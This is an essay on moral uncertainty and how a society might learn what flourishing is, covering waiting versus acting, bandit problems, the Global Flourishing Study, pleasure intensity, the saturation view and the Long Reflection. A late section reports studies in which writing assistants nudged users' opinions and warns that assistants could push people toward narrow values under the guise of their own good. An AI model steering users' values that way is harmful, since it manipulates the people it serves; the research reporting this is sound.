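| Chance that the inquiry is right | Expected value of choosing afterwards | 0.1% risk a year | 1% risk a year | 10% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 510 | 51 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 420 | 42 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 7.4 | 200 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 6.5 | 77 | 8 | 0.7 |

If the risk is a tenth as high, it is worth waiting about ten times as long to learn more. So by lowering the risk, the security group in the earlier example makes the research institute's work more valuable. If the institute could settle the question in twenty years, waiting for its answer would be worth 8.2 at a risk of 1% a year and 9.8 at 0.1%. If the risk were above about 2.5% a year, the society would do better to choose policy A at once.

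These results depend heavily on the assumption that acting now secures the 6. That assumption is reasonable if the benefits come immediately, as when a charity treats patients, or if the choice itself ends the danger. But many of the benefits of a good society would arrive over centuries, and a catastrophe would destroy them whether the society had chosen early or late. In the extreme case, where all the benefits of both options would come after the wait, the risk reduces the value of both equally, so waiting is better at any level of risk. The risk is then no reason to choose quickly, though it is still a strong reason to work on safety.

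The calculation also assumes that people will act on what they learn. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a dictator who finds out what is good and doesn't care, or who refuses to find out for fear of being moved by it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that those in charge will follow the evidence, and otherwise they will choose A regardless. Waiting is then worth at most 8 instead of 10, and at a risk of 1% a year, the longest worthwhile wait falls from 51 years to 29.

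If knowledge arrives gradually, the society can stop early, perhaps after a few years, once it has learned most of what it needs. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) models a choice between two rewards, one of which has an unknown value that the chooser estimates from a series of noisy observations. Delaying the choice is often best in this model, especially when the rewards are hard to tell apart at first and each further observation requires little sacrifice. The same pattern appears in the two-policy case, where the policies start out close, at 6 and 5.2. If the society were 95% sure of H1, it should wait only about five years for a certain answer at a risk of 1% a year.

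### Learning by trying things

A society can learn as it goes, by trying one way of living, seeing how it works out and then trying another. The standard model of this is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and each pull may win money and also gives some information about that machine. The gambler can exploit, by playing the machine that looks best so far, or explore, by trying another in case it is better.

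Suppose that one machine pays $1 on 60% of pulls. A second machine pays $1 either every time or never, and there is a 40% chance that it always pays. With one pull left, the gambler should play the first machine. With ten pulls left, the gambler should try the second machine, stay with it if it pays, and go back to the first if it doesn't. This wins $7.24 on average, compared with $6 from playing only the first machine. Exploring is worthwhile in this example whenever at least three pulls remain.

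Early experiments are worth more when the future is longer, so a gambler who expects the casino to close soon should explore less. It can even make sense to try an option that currently looks worse. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* finds that when getting closer to a reward gives a better view of it, the best policy is sometimes to approach the reward that looks somewhat worse, purely to learn more about it.

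But the gambler can always go back to the other machine, whereas a lock-in, such as a permanent handover of control to AI, would be like a pull that takes away all the other machines. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests ways to keep such choices open for longer, including a temporary ban on claiming territory in space and treaties that governments have to reauthorise explicitly. These measures would make a one-off choice more like a repeated one, so people could still use what they learned from it.

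The gambler also knows that the aim is to win dollars, whereas a society experimenting with ways of living has no agreed measure of success. Suppose a volunteer community ends up with more pleasure and less achievement than its neighbours. A hedonist would call the experiment a success, while an objective list theorist might call it a failure, and repeating it would not settle their disagreement. Trying a way of life can still teach people something about value, as it might teach the young monk who has never lived outside a monastery, but they have to judge what the experience shows.

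### How much is at stake on each view?

In the two-policy case, the society weighted each moral view's verdict by its credence in that view. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness on a given view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Following whichever view you find most likely would be simpler, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if you were 51% sure that a certain species of animal does not matter morally, this rule could let you do these animals massive harm for a tiny benefit to one person.

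To weigh the two views together, the society has to know how their units compare. The next table multiplies all the values under H2 by a constant and leaves those under H1 unchanged. Someone certain of H2 would make the same choices in every row.

| Scale of H2 | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Best choice now | Value of learning the truth | Longest wait at 1% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
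| Half | 6 | 3.2 | A | 2 | 29 years |
| Original | 6 | 5.2 | A | 4 | 51 years |
| Double | 6 | 9.2 | B | 4.8 | 42 years |
| Ten times | 6 | 41.2 | B | 4.8 | 11 years |

Policy B overtakes policy A if the scale of H2 rises by more than 20%, and the society could not find out which scale is right by studying what the policies do. The scale also affects how long to wait. When far more is at stake on H2, the society would choose B even without learning more. The most it can gain from learning is then 4.8, from the 60% chance of discovering that A is better by 8, which is much less than the 41.2 it would put at risk by waiting.

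MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show how two different scales can both seem natural. Harry is choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal. On the ordinary view, an animal's welfare counts for one ten-thousandth as much as a human's, and eating the chicken is worth 99. Harry also thinks that all animals, including humans, might matter equally. If this means that animals matter ten thousand times more than on the ordinary view, eating the chicken is worth −9,900. If it means that humans matter ten thousand times less, eating the chicken is worth −0.99. If Harry thinks the two views are equally likely, he should avoid the chicken on the first scale and eat it on the second.

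Philosophers have proposed several ways to set the scale. Some start from values that the views share. If two people agree about welfare but only one thinks that beauty also matters, we can treat a unit of welfare as equal on both views. This is harder with a utilitarian and a Kantian, because it is much less clear what they have in common. Ted Lockhart's method treats the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large on every view. With only two options, this always favours the more probable view, so the society would choose A. But the exchange rate between views can change when the list of options changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can lead someone to make a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative on every view they take seriously.

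A later proposal equalises how widely each view's values vary across all possible options, not just those on offer. But there are infinitely many possible options, and no obvious way to decide how much each should count. Some moral theories do not involve amounts. A Kantian may think murder and lying are both wrong without thinking that one is ten times as wrong as the other. For theories that only rank options, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord borrow a voting method that gives options points according to their place in each ranking.

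Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that weighing moral views should also take account of circumstances. For example, consequentialists assume that they can tell how their actions will change the world, but often they cannot. But allowing for such factors can make an option come out worse overall even though every moral view ranks it higher. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group can reverse when the groups are combined.

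A society that cannot settle which scale is right can still test how much the choice of policy depends on it. Policy A is the better choice now on any scale up to 1.2 times the original, so anyone recommending it only has to argue that the right scale is below that.

### Could it be rational to refuse an answer?

Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, finds that two principles that seem equally obvious conflict for people who are unsure how to treat risk. One is that we should accept free information about what we ought to do, and the other is that free information about facts is always worth having.

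Rita can gamble on a fair coin, getting 96 for heads and nothing for tails, or she can pass and keep 32. The gamble has an expected value of 48. It is worth only 24 on a cautious rule that squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, as in Pettigrew's model of extinction. Rita thinks the two rules are equally likely to be correct, and an oracle offers to tell her which one is. If she asks, she will gamble on learning that expected value is the correct rule and pass on learning that the cautious rule is.

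| | Expected value | Value on the cautious rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle, then choose | 40 | 22 | 31 |

Under both rules, asking the oracle is worse than gambling, and it has the lowest average score of any option. Rita should therefore not ask if she maximises expected choiceworthiness in the usual way. Russell considers a different calculation, which uses each rule only for the cases in which that rule is correct. Asking then scores 40, the average of 48 and 32, and becomes the best option.

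However, anyone who adopts this calculation may have reason to avoid learning facts. Rico, who is also unsure about the two rules, can keep 23 or take a gamble that depends on two coin tosses. If expected value is the correct rule, the gamble pays 23 however the coins land. If the cautious rule is correct, it pays 96 for two heads, nothing for heads and then tails, and 32 if the first coin lands tails. The gamble is worth 22 on the cautious rule, so Rico should keep the 23. Now suppose he can see the first coin before deciding. On the cautious rule, the gamble would be worth 24 after heads and 32 after tails, so he would take it either way. If he looks, he will therefore take a gamble that he now thinks is worse than keeping the 23, so he should refuse to look.

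Russell doesn't know which principle to give up. Perhaps we should not always want to learn normative truths, or perhaps people who are unsure about risk should sometimes avoid facts. The conflict might also count in favour of cautious theories, which already allow people to avoid information. But the conflict arises only for people who are unsure about risk. Russell notes that doubt about which outcomes are valuable need not cause it. Someone who is sure that we should maximise expected value, but unsure whether achievement matters as well as pleasure, can consistently want to learn about both values and facts. The two-policy calculation works for that person, but it may not work for someone who thinks extreme caution about the worst outcomes could be right.

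### Would reflection lead to one answer?

The calculations above assume that either H1 or H2 is true and that inquiry can reveal which. Anti-realists can replace the true view with whatever they would want after ideal reflection. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that such reflection would lead to a single answer. People's values are a messy mix of feelings, habits and principles, and the values someone reaches after reflection may depend on which books they read first or whom they meet.

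Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would turn them into one too. Should their ideal reflection include reading it? They might call the novel brainwashing before reading it, but would say afterwards that it had opened their eyes. Experience machines raise a similar problem if people who use them come to believe that time spent in them is the highest good.

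It is hard to say which process of reflection should have authority. Knowing every fact would prevent mistakes about the effects of our actions, but it might not tell us how to weigh conflicting values. A being that knew everything might also be so unlike us that we would have little reason to trust its preferences. If we choose the process we favour now, we may be making a mistake that more reflection would correct. Choosing the process we would favour after ideal reflection is circular, like using the best voting system to pick a voting system.

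This affects what the 10 in the two-policy case means. Suppose H1 describes the altruist's present values and H2 describes egoism. After reading the novel, the altruist chooses policy B and says the result is worth 10, but it is worth only 2 by the values they started with. London and Mohseni exclude such changes from their theorem, which applies only to people who are working out more precisely what they already care about and who trust what reflection will show.

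Carlsmith accepts that different processes of reflection might still agree on a lot. Hardly any plausible ideal version of a person would want to eat as many bricks as possible or fill the universe with helium, so reflection can rule out some serious mistakes even if it does not identify one best future. Beyond that, Carlsmith thinks people have to decide what to value instead of always trying to predict what a wiser self would say, and waiting longer would not remove the need to decide.

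## How do people find out what flourishing is, and what has been found?

The calculations about waiting used an invented figure for the chance that moral inquiry is right, but the real chance depends on how people inquire. They can try out ways of living, survey how lives are going, study how intense pleasure and pain become, or argue about what matters. These methods fail in different ways.

### Living differently

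John Stuart Mill made the classic case for learning by trying in *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He wanted "different experiments of living", with people free to try any way of life that does not injure others. He argued that people are fallible and that most of what they take for truth is only half-truth. Until they are much better at seeing every side of a question, he thought, it helps to have different ways of life for the same reason it helps to have different opinions. He thought custom could not replace these experiments, because earlier generations may have had too narrow an experience or drawn the wrong lessons from it, and a custom that suits most people may not suit a particular person.

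Lee (2003), in *Experiments in Living*, notes that Mill also thought people who live by custom instead of by their own character lack one of the main ingredients of happiness. If he was right, choosing your own way of life has value even when nobody learns anything from the experiment.

MacAskill extends the idea to whole societies in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He wants a "morally exploratory" world, in which better norms and institutions tend to win out over time. That requires many different cultures and political systems, perhaps including charter cities, which have different laws from the country around them. It also requires fairly free migration, because where people choose to move is some evidence of which societies are better to live in. No single culture should become powerful enough to end this comparison early.

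The evidence from migration is easy to misread. People move for higher wages, stay because they cannot get a visa, and take children who had no say. Societies also spread through conquest and high birth rates, which may have little to do with how well their members live. In small communities, average life ratings can rise just because unhappy members leave. Suppose 100 people join a commune, and half rate their lives there at 8 out of 10 and half at 4. If the second group leaves, the average rises from 6 to 8 without anybody's life getting better.

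Experiments have taught people things that would have been hard to learn by argument. For decades, many Israeli kibbutzim had children sleep in communal houses away from their parents, partly to free women from domestic work and raise children as equals. In 1994, the psychologist Abraham Sagi and colleagues reported that infants who slept there were less often securely attached to their mothers than kibbutz infants who slept at home. The kibbutzim had given up the practice by the end of the 1990s. The experiment was evidence against the founders' factual assumption about what children need.

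The standard by which people judge an experiment is harder to test. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991 that Mill's own life provides an example of such a test. His father raised him on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good, and trained him to take pleasure in the general happiness. At twenty, Mill realised that he would not be happy even if all his plans for reforming society succeeded, and he fell into a long depression. Reading poetry helped him recover, and he came to think that feelings need cultivating and that some pleasures are better in kind than others. On Anderson's account, Mill had lived by Bentham's theory and found that it could not explain his experience.

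A follower of Bentham could reply that Mill's depression was bad because it was painful and poetry was good because it relieved the pain, so only his father's method of producing pleasure failed. Mill's life can therefore count against a theory of value or only against a theory of education. Still, a standard becomes harder to believe when people who sincerely adopted it later reject it.

### Asking 200,000 people

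The largest attempt to measure flourishing directly is the Global Flourishing Study, a survey that will follow the same people for five years. The study cost $43.4 million, according to Templeton Religion Trust (2023), one of its funders. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Flourishing Study*, reported the first results from 202,898 people in 22 countries, counting Hong Kong as one. The polling company Gallup collected most of the answers in 2023, using samples meant to represent each country's adults.

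VanderWeele and colleagues define flourishing as how far every part of someone's life is going well, including the person's community and surroundings. Their main index covers only the individual aspects, because they expect more agreement across cultures about those than about the right kind of community or government. The index averages twelve answers, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Domain | What the two questions cover |
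|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life; how happy one usually feels |
| Health | Physical health; mental health |
| Meaning | Whether what one does is worthwhile; understanding one's purpose |
| Character | Always acting to promote good; giving up happiness now for more later |
| Relationships | Contentment with them; whether they are as satisfying as one would like |
| Financial stability | Worry about monthly expenses; worry about safety, food or housing |

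Across all countries, people with jobs averaged 7.20 and unemployed people 6.51. Married people averaged 7.34 and divorced people 6.85. People who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67, compared with 6.86 for those who never went. Scores were about 7.0 from age 18 to 49 and rose to 7.36 among people aged 80 or over.

Some of these patterns hold nearly everywhere, but others do not. In every country, people who frequently attended religious services scored higher than people who never did, but the gap was 2.33 points in Hong Kong and only 0.15 in India. Single people scored higher than married people in India and Tanzania, and scores mostly fell with age in Poland and Tanzania. Advice based on a strong overall pattern can therefore be poor advice for a particular country.

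Richer countries did not generally do better. Without the two financial questions, Indonesia came first with 8.47, followed by Mexico and the Philippines, while Japan came last with 5.93. Deseret News (2025) cited a CNN report that many of the top scorers do not rank highly in assessments of the world's happiest countries. Such assessments often use Cantril's ladder, on which people rate their lives from the worst to the best possible for them. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder* used the same survey to compare the ladder with a plain question about satisfaction, and the difference it found shows that similar questions can measure different things.

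Whether to include money also changes the order of countries.

| Country | Rank without financial questions | Rank with them |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1 | 1 |
| Mexico | 2 | 4 |
| Israel | 4 | 2 |
| Brazil | 9 | 15 |
| United States | 15 | 12 |
| Sweden | 18 | 13 |
| Japan | 22 | 22 |

Brazil scores well ahead of Sweden on a ten-question measure of flourishing, but slightly behind it when two questions about financial security are added. Surveying more people would not show which ranking is right, because that depends on whether financial security is part of flourishing or only a cause of it. VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on this and publish both rankings.

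Anyone who designs an index has to decide such matters. Equal weights mean that someone who scores 9 on both happiness questions and 3 on both meaning questions gets the same total as someone with those scores reversed. A hedonist would ask why meaning and character count at all unless they affect how people feel. An objective list theorist might object that a cruel fanatic who sincerely says he always promotes good can get full marks for character. A contented person who knows of no alternatives, like the young monk in the earlier example, may score highly on everything.

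The numbers also depend on how people use the scale. If Japanese respondents avoid extreme answers and Indonesian respondents do not, part of the gap between them reflects answering habits rather than how their lives are going. Comparisons within a country are safer, though they do not establish causes. Adults who remembered abuse in childhood scored 0.34 points lower than others, after adjustment for other childhood circumstances. VanderWeele and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor could account for this difference if it were linked to both abuse and low flourishing by a ratio of about 1.7. Unhappy adults may also remember their childhoods as worse than they were.

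Following the same people over time should help researchers tell cause from effect. If churchgoers flourish more, researchers can check whether attendance came first. Baylor University's *Waves 1 and 2 of the Global Flourishing Study* (2026) announced that data from the first two annual rounds became open to everyone in April 2026. The accompanying press release, quoted in Experimental Theology's *The Shape of Joy* (2026), highlighted young adults, who had the lowest scores in many countries.

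*Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties of using the new data. The study now includes mainland China, but only 62% of first-round participants answered the second annual survey, including 84% in the United States, 32% in Brazil and 24% in Hong Kong. Statistical weights can correct for the loss of less educated people, for example, but not for the loss of people whose lives went wrong in ways that nobody recorded. The gap between rounds averaged 418 days but varied a good deal, so some people had more time to change than others. In Israel, some participants first answered before the attack of 7 October 2023 and others after it.

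Padgett and colleagues also mention new questions about how much participants value each domain of flourishing. Researchers could use these to weight each person's answers by that person's own priorities, which would make the index less dependent on its designers' views. They would still be assuming that people's present priorities are the right guide to what is good for them.

### How good or bad can experience get?

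A scale from 0 to 10 may also hide the experiences that matter most. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) proposes that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and a heavy-tailed distribution is one in which extreme cases are much more common than in a bell curve.

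They tested the idea in 2019 with a pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After they removed likely bots, 97 people remained. These people described their most and second most intense pleasures and pains, rated each on a slider from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times as intense the first was as the second. The median answer was two for both pleasure and pain. A quarter of the answers about pain were five or more, even after Gómez-Emilsson and Percy excluded answers of 100 or above.

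On the sliders, however, the median scores for the two worst pains were 9.6 and 8.0, which implies a ratio of only 1.2. Well over 80% of people gave a larger ratio when asked for one directly. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use the scale evenly up to about 8 or 9 and then squeeze everything more intense into the remaining space.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy get from a ratio of two to a range of a hundred by imagining a ladder of experiences, each twice as intense as the one below, so that six or seven doublings are enough. But a person's most intense experience may be an outlier, with the second, third and fourth close together, and then we can infer little about the rest of the ladder from the gap at the top. In their simulations, a heavy-tailed distribution matched the answers better than a bell curve. This assumes that people meant their answers literally, though, and "twice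 as bad" may just mean "much worse". We can't rule that out with a sample of 97 people, all answering from memory.

The main evidence on the other side comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Weber's law holds that the smallest change people can notice is a fixed fraction of the original stimulus. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 110 can just tell 1,000 grams from about 1,100. Gustav Fechner inferred in the nineteenth century that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. With a threshold of 10%, making a stimulus ten times as strong takes about 24 noticeable steps, and making it a hundred times as strong takes about 48. If pleasure follows this rule, very large improvements in people's circumstances might produce only modest improvements in how they feel.

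Berkovich and Meiran (2024), in *Both Pleasant and Unpleasant Emotional Feelings Follow Weber’s Law*, found that the law held for pleasant feelings when they asked undergraduates without depression about positive feelings, and for unpleasant feelings when they asked about negative ones. Their earlier study used pictures to produce emotions, and PsyPost's *Intriguing new study reveals positive emotions follow a classical psychophysical law* points out that pictures can produce only a limited range of intensity. So the laboratory evidence is about fairly mild feelings, while the survey evidence is about the most extreme moments of people's lives, and we can't infer much about either from the other.

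Both could be right. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that pleasure may follow a logarithmic rule within each kind of experience but differ hugely between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but either might be vastly better than eating ice cream.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also answer Weber's law by saying that a pain can get worse without the sufferer being able to tell. This is hard to reconcile with their own explanation of "a hundred times as intense". They ask us to imagine raising someone's pain very slowly and counting each increase the person notices. If intensity is the number of noticeable steps, increases the person doesn't notice should not add to it.

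People's choices between imaginary lives suggest a limit on how good experience can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares ten years in which every moment is as good as the best experiences of your life with three days of the best experience possible, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Anyone who prefers the first option values the best possible experience at no more than about 1,200 times the best they have had. But they may simply be unable to imagine it. We did not evolve to be happy, so beings with different minds might be capable of much greater joy. How much greater affects whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest. That question is about the distant future, and we can learn little about it from present surveys.

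The health charity already needs to know whether every point on the pain scale represents the same amount of pain. Suppose one treatment reduces ten people's pain from 5 to 4, and another reduces three people's pain from 10 to 8. If every point counts equally, the first does more good, by 10 to 6. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy recommend checking whether such conclusions still hold if the step from 8 to 10 is as large as the step from 0 to 8. On that assumption, the second treatment does more good, by 24 to 10. Relieving the worst pain, such as that of cluster headaches, might then deserve far more money than standard surveys imply.

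### Building a theory

Philosophers use their considered judgements about cases as another kind of evidence. They look for principles that fit the judgements and work out what else the principles imply. When the two conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure. A recent example is Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on work with Christian Tarsney.

MacAskill compares two imaginary worlds. In one, a vast number of people lead excellent lives that are all very different. In the other, the same number of people exist, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first world. MacAskill judges the varied world to be better, but most theories that rank populations imply that the world of copies is better. If being better off is all that counts, raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off person must be an improvement. Replacing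 everyone with copies of that person would then leave welfare levels unchanged, so it should make no difference.

Nobody has yet had to choose between such worlds. If digital minds become possible, a civilisation could find the design that produces the most welfare per unit of energy and run vast numbers of copies of it. If welfare is all that matters, it should do so.

The saturation view avoids this by giving each additional near-duplicate of an experience less value. MacAskill pictures all possible kinds of experience laid out on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience shines a light on its own spot and the area around it. The first few make an area much brighter, but later ones add little, and no area can exceed a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness from good experiences minus a similar total for bad ones.

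His simplified version has nine cells in a square. An experience in one of the outer cells spreads its welfare equally over that cell and its neighbours. A cell that receives an amount *x* of welfare then contributes *x*/(*x* + 1) to the value of the world, so its contribution approaches 1 but never reaches it. The table applies this rule to two worlds with the same total welfare. In one, all the welfare comes from a single kind of experience, in the middle of a side, and spreads over six cells. In the other, it comes in equal shares from the kinds of experience in the eight outer cells.

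| Total welfare | Value with one kind of experience | Value with eight kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 24 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 240 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| Upper limit | 6 | 9 |

Variety hardly matters when there is little welfare. Once there is a lot, making the world of copies larger adds almost nothing to its value, and it can never be as good as a moderately large varied world.

MacAskill applies the same model to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If value is total welfare, then for any population with wonderful lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. In the nine-cell version, barely good experiences can light only the central cell, so their value stays below 1 however many there are. Because total value can't exceed 9, the model also limits which gambles are worth taking. If a guaranteed outcome is worth 6, a gamble between a better outcome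 and one worth 0 is justified only if the chance of the better outcome is above two-thirds.

Critics can object that the theory gets the right answers because MacAskill built them in. He says openly that one defence of confining barely good experiences to a small area is that it fits our judgements about such cases. Another, independent reason he gives is that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, may never be only barely good. That reason helps less if the theory applies to whole lives, because a life that mixes ecstasy with agony can be barely worth living overall and still contain every kind of experience.

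Suffering is a more serious problem for the theory. If bad experiences saturate too, then adding to suffering that is already common makes the world almost no worse. Suppose the nine-cell world contains 2,400 units of one kind of misery that spreads over six cells. Another 240 units would reduce the world's value by only about 0.001. One barely good experience, with a welfare of 0.005, could more than make up for that if the world had nothing like it. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that it could then be right to send endless blissful people to eternal torment so that somebody could eat an M&M. If suffering does not saturate, the theory avoids this result, but then a tiny chance of suffering on a large enough scale can outweigh a near-certain utopia. MacAskill regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his view.

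Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the whole approach, arguing that people discover what is worth caring about by living and that nobody could map experiences in advance. This is close to Mill's position. But even an incomplete map may help us see some of what to avoid, and MacAskill's argument gives a reason to want varied lives even after all the experiments are over.

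Conceptual work can uncover what principles imply, as the draft does by showing that a few plausible ones lead to a future of copies, which someone could easily have accepted without noticing. But it cannot make anyone agree that the copies would be a loss. MacAskill considers whether we like variety only because it helps people learn, or as a hedge against being wrong about what is good. He thinks these explanations don't fully account for the intuition that variety matters, but a reader who thinks they do has no reason to accept the theory.

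### Deliberating together, and with AI

A citizens' assembly puts such questions to people who are not philosophers. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group roughly resembles the population. The members hear evidence from experts and campaigners and discuss it in small groups before voting. Ireland's assembly of 2016–2018 had 99 members and a chair. After several weekends on abortion, 64% voted that it should be lawful whatever the reason. In a 2018 referendum, about 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

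The assembly showed that ordinary people can discuss a bitter moral dispute in detail and reach a decision that the public will accept. It did not show that their decision was right, since a vote gives someone who thinks abortion is wrong no reason to change their mind. Assemblies usually answer a government's question about a law or policy. A question like "What makes a life go well?" would give them much less to decide.

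AI could make deliberation cheaper and perhaps better. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes AI-assisted moral reflection before any lock-in, and AI systems that surpass humans at inventing ethical arguments. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a test of the Habermas Machine, a system that used a small group's written opinions to draft a statement the group might endorse, then revised it in response to criticism. Participants in Britain tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

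In 2025, the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues compared moral advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times*. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's. Both experiments measure what people like or agree with. But a fluent writer can make weak advice sound wise, and a group can become less divided by converging on a mistaken view. A better test would check whether people notice considerations they had missed, and whether they still endorse their new views months later, after hearing the best objections.

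AI may also influence people who never set out to reflect on their values. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, note that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. They want developers to build systems that support flourishing as well as avoid harm. But they warn that such a system could contain hidden assumptions about value, push users towards a limited set of values, and present this as being for the users' own good. To guard against this, they propose letting users and communities choose what the system helps them pursue, and having many centres of oversight instead of one.

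They cite the Global Flourishing Study among the research that could guide such systems. If it did, the study's design would matter more. The debatable decision to weight six domains equally, which affects a ranking of countries when used in a survey, could affect the advice that millions of people receive from a popular assistant about whether to leave a job or a marriage.

There is some experimental evidence that assistants can shift people's opinions without being asked for advice. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Those who used a writing assistant set up to favour one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey moved in the same direction. The experiment shows how assistants could make people's values more alike, but not that ordinary ones are doing so, because it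 tested only one topic and a deliberately biased tool.

If it did, the other methods would also be less reliable. Mill's experiments are informative because people try different things, and a thousand communities that plan their lives with the same assistant may be running only a few different experiments. When people with different backgrounds reflect separately and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is some reason to trust it, but a weaker one if they all talked it through with the same system. Researchers could check by having some groups reflect without AI and others with systems trained on different principles, and seeing whether the groups still agree.

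## Can the search for values wait until humanity is safe?

Surveys, experiments in living and philosophical argument are all slow, and a catastrophe could end them at any point. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord therefore proposes that humanity first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and will stay low. People would then work out what they really want, during a period he calls the Long Reflection. They would wait until after that to set out to achieve humanity's potential, perhaps by settling other star systems.

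Proposals for the length of the reflection run from centuries to a million years or more. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Long reflection* collects figures from Ord, Greaves and colleagues, MacAskill, and Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI. In Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, Stefan Torges recalls that in 2018 MacAskill also imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. The right-hand column of the table shows how low a constant yearly risk of catastrophe would have to be for humanity to have a 90% chance of getting through the reflection.

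| Who proposed it | Length | Highest yearly risk for a 90% chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | Centuries or more | 1 in 2,800 (for 300 years) |
| MacAskill (2018) | Maybe 10,000 years | 1 in 95,000 |
| Greaves and colleagues (2019) | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | 1 in 280,000 (for 30,000 years) |
| MacAskill (2018, in another interview) | Perhaps a million years | 1 in 9.5 million |
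| Dai (2019) | Thousands or millions of years | 1 in 28,000 (for 3,000 years) to 1 in 28 million (for 3 million) |

The Stern Review assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity would have a 74% chance of surviving 300 years of reflection, but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. A short reflection could therefore begin in a moderately safe world, while a very long one would need a level of safety that nobody knows how to reach.

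People would also have to avoid irreversible steps. Ord wants them to be confident enough about the broad shape of what they are aiming for before they take any bold step that might lock in much of the future, such as genetically improving human biology. He doesn't ask for certainty before every big decision.

Debate would also have to stay open, so that an unpopular view could win if it had the better arguments. This may be the hardest condition to check. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias worries that the ideas that dominate a long reflection will be those that spread best, like parasites. Someone living through the reflection might find it hard to tell this from moral progress.

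### Would everyone have to stand still?

The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in 2021. He argues that people's small choices tend to move together, and that within a few decades they regularly add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo, even if that is possible in principle. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. He thinks this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

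He also quotes the blogger Felix Stocker, who objected in 2020 that many individuals and groups would have to give up short-term gains. Stocker expects that only authoritarian institutions could stop them from acting in their own interest.

Ord does not want the world to become one country, partly because that could bring global totalitarianism or lock in bad values. He guesses that existential security needs only the minimum of binding international rules required to stop people in one or two countries from putting everyone's future at risk. This is a reasonable answer for engineered pathogens but less convincing for the reflection itself, which requires holding back people who threaten nobody's life, such as a company that wants to claim an asteroid.

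Ord could reply that he does not want to hold back most social change. When a regional language dies out, the loss is irreversible, but later generations are still about as free as before to decide what a good society would be. But small changes can add up to the kind he does want to hold back. Suppose parents can select embryos, and each generation chooses slightly more ambitious children. No couple takes a bold step, but after ten generations the people reflecting on values may have different temperaments and judge ways of life differently. An authority could prevent this only by regulating every couple's choice.

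Hanson's objection is strong against a plan to keep society as it is for thousands of years, but weaker against a plan to postpone a few large steps. He allows that it might be possible to slow change in limited areas for limited times.

*Viatopia and Buy-In* is more hopeful. It argues that most people are content once they have enough, and that advanced AI could give everyone far more than that, so people might accept some restraints while progress continued in other areas. Abundance would make restraint easier to accept, but a group that wants to settle the stars for religious reasons, for example, won't give up because it is comfortable. The contented majority would still have to decide whether to stop it.

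### Would it ever end?

Hanson also worries that centuries of long reflection would lead many people to regard a static world of moral discussion as proper, or even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going, perhaps for ever. Stocker asks why anyone would want to stop if humanity could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophy project.

Whether the reflection continues depends heavily on what happens by default. Suppose ten blocs of countries decide independently, and each is 90% likely to want it to continue. If it continues unless all ten agree to end it, the chance that it ends is one in ten billion. With the same preferences, that chance rises to 65% if the reflection ends unless all ten agree to renew it.

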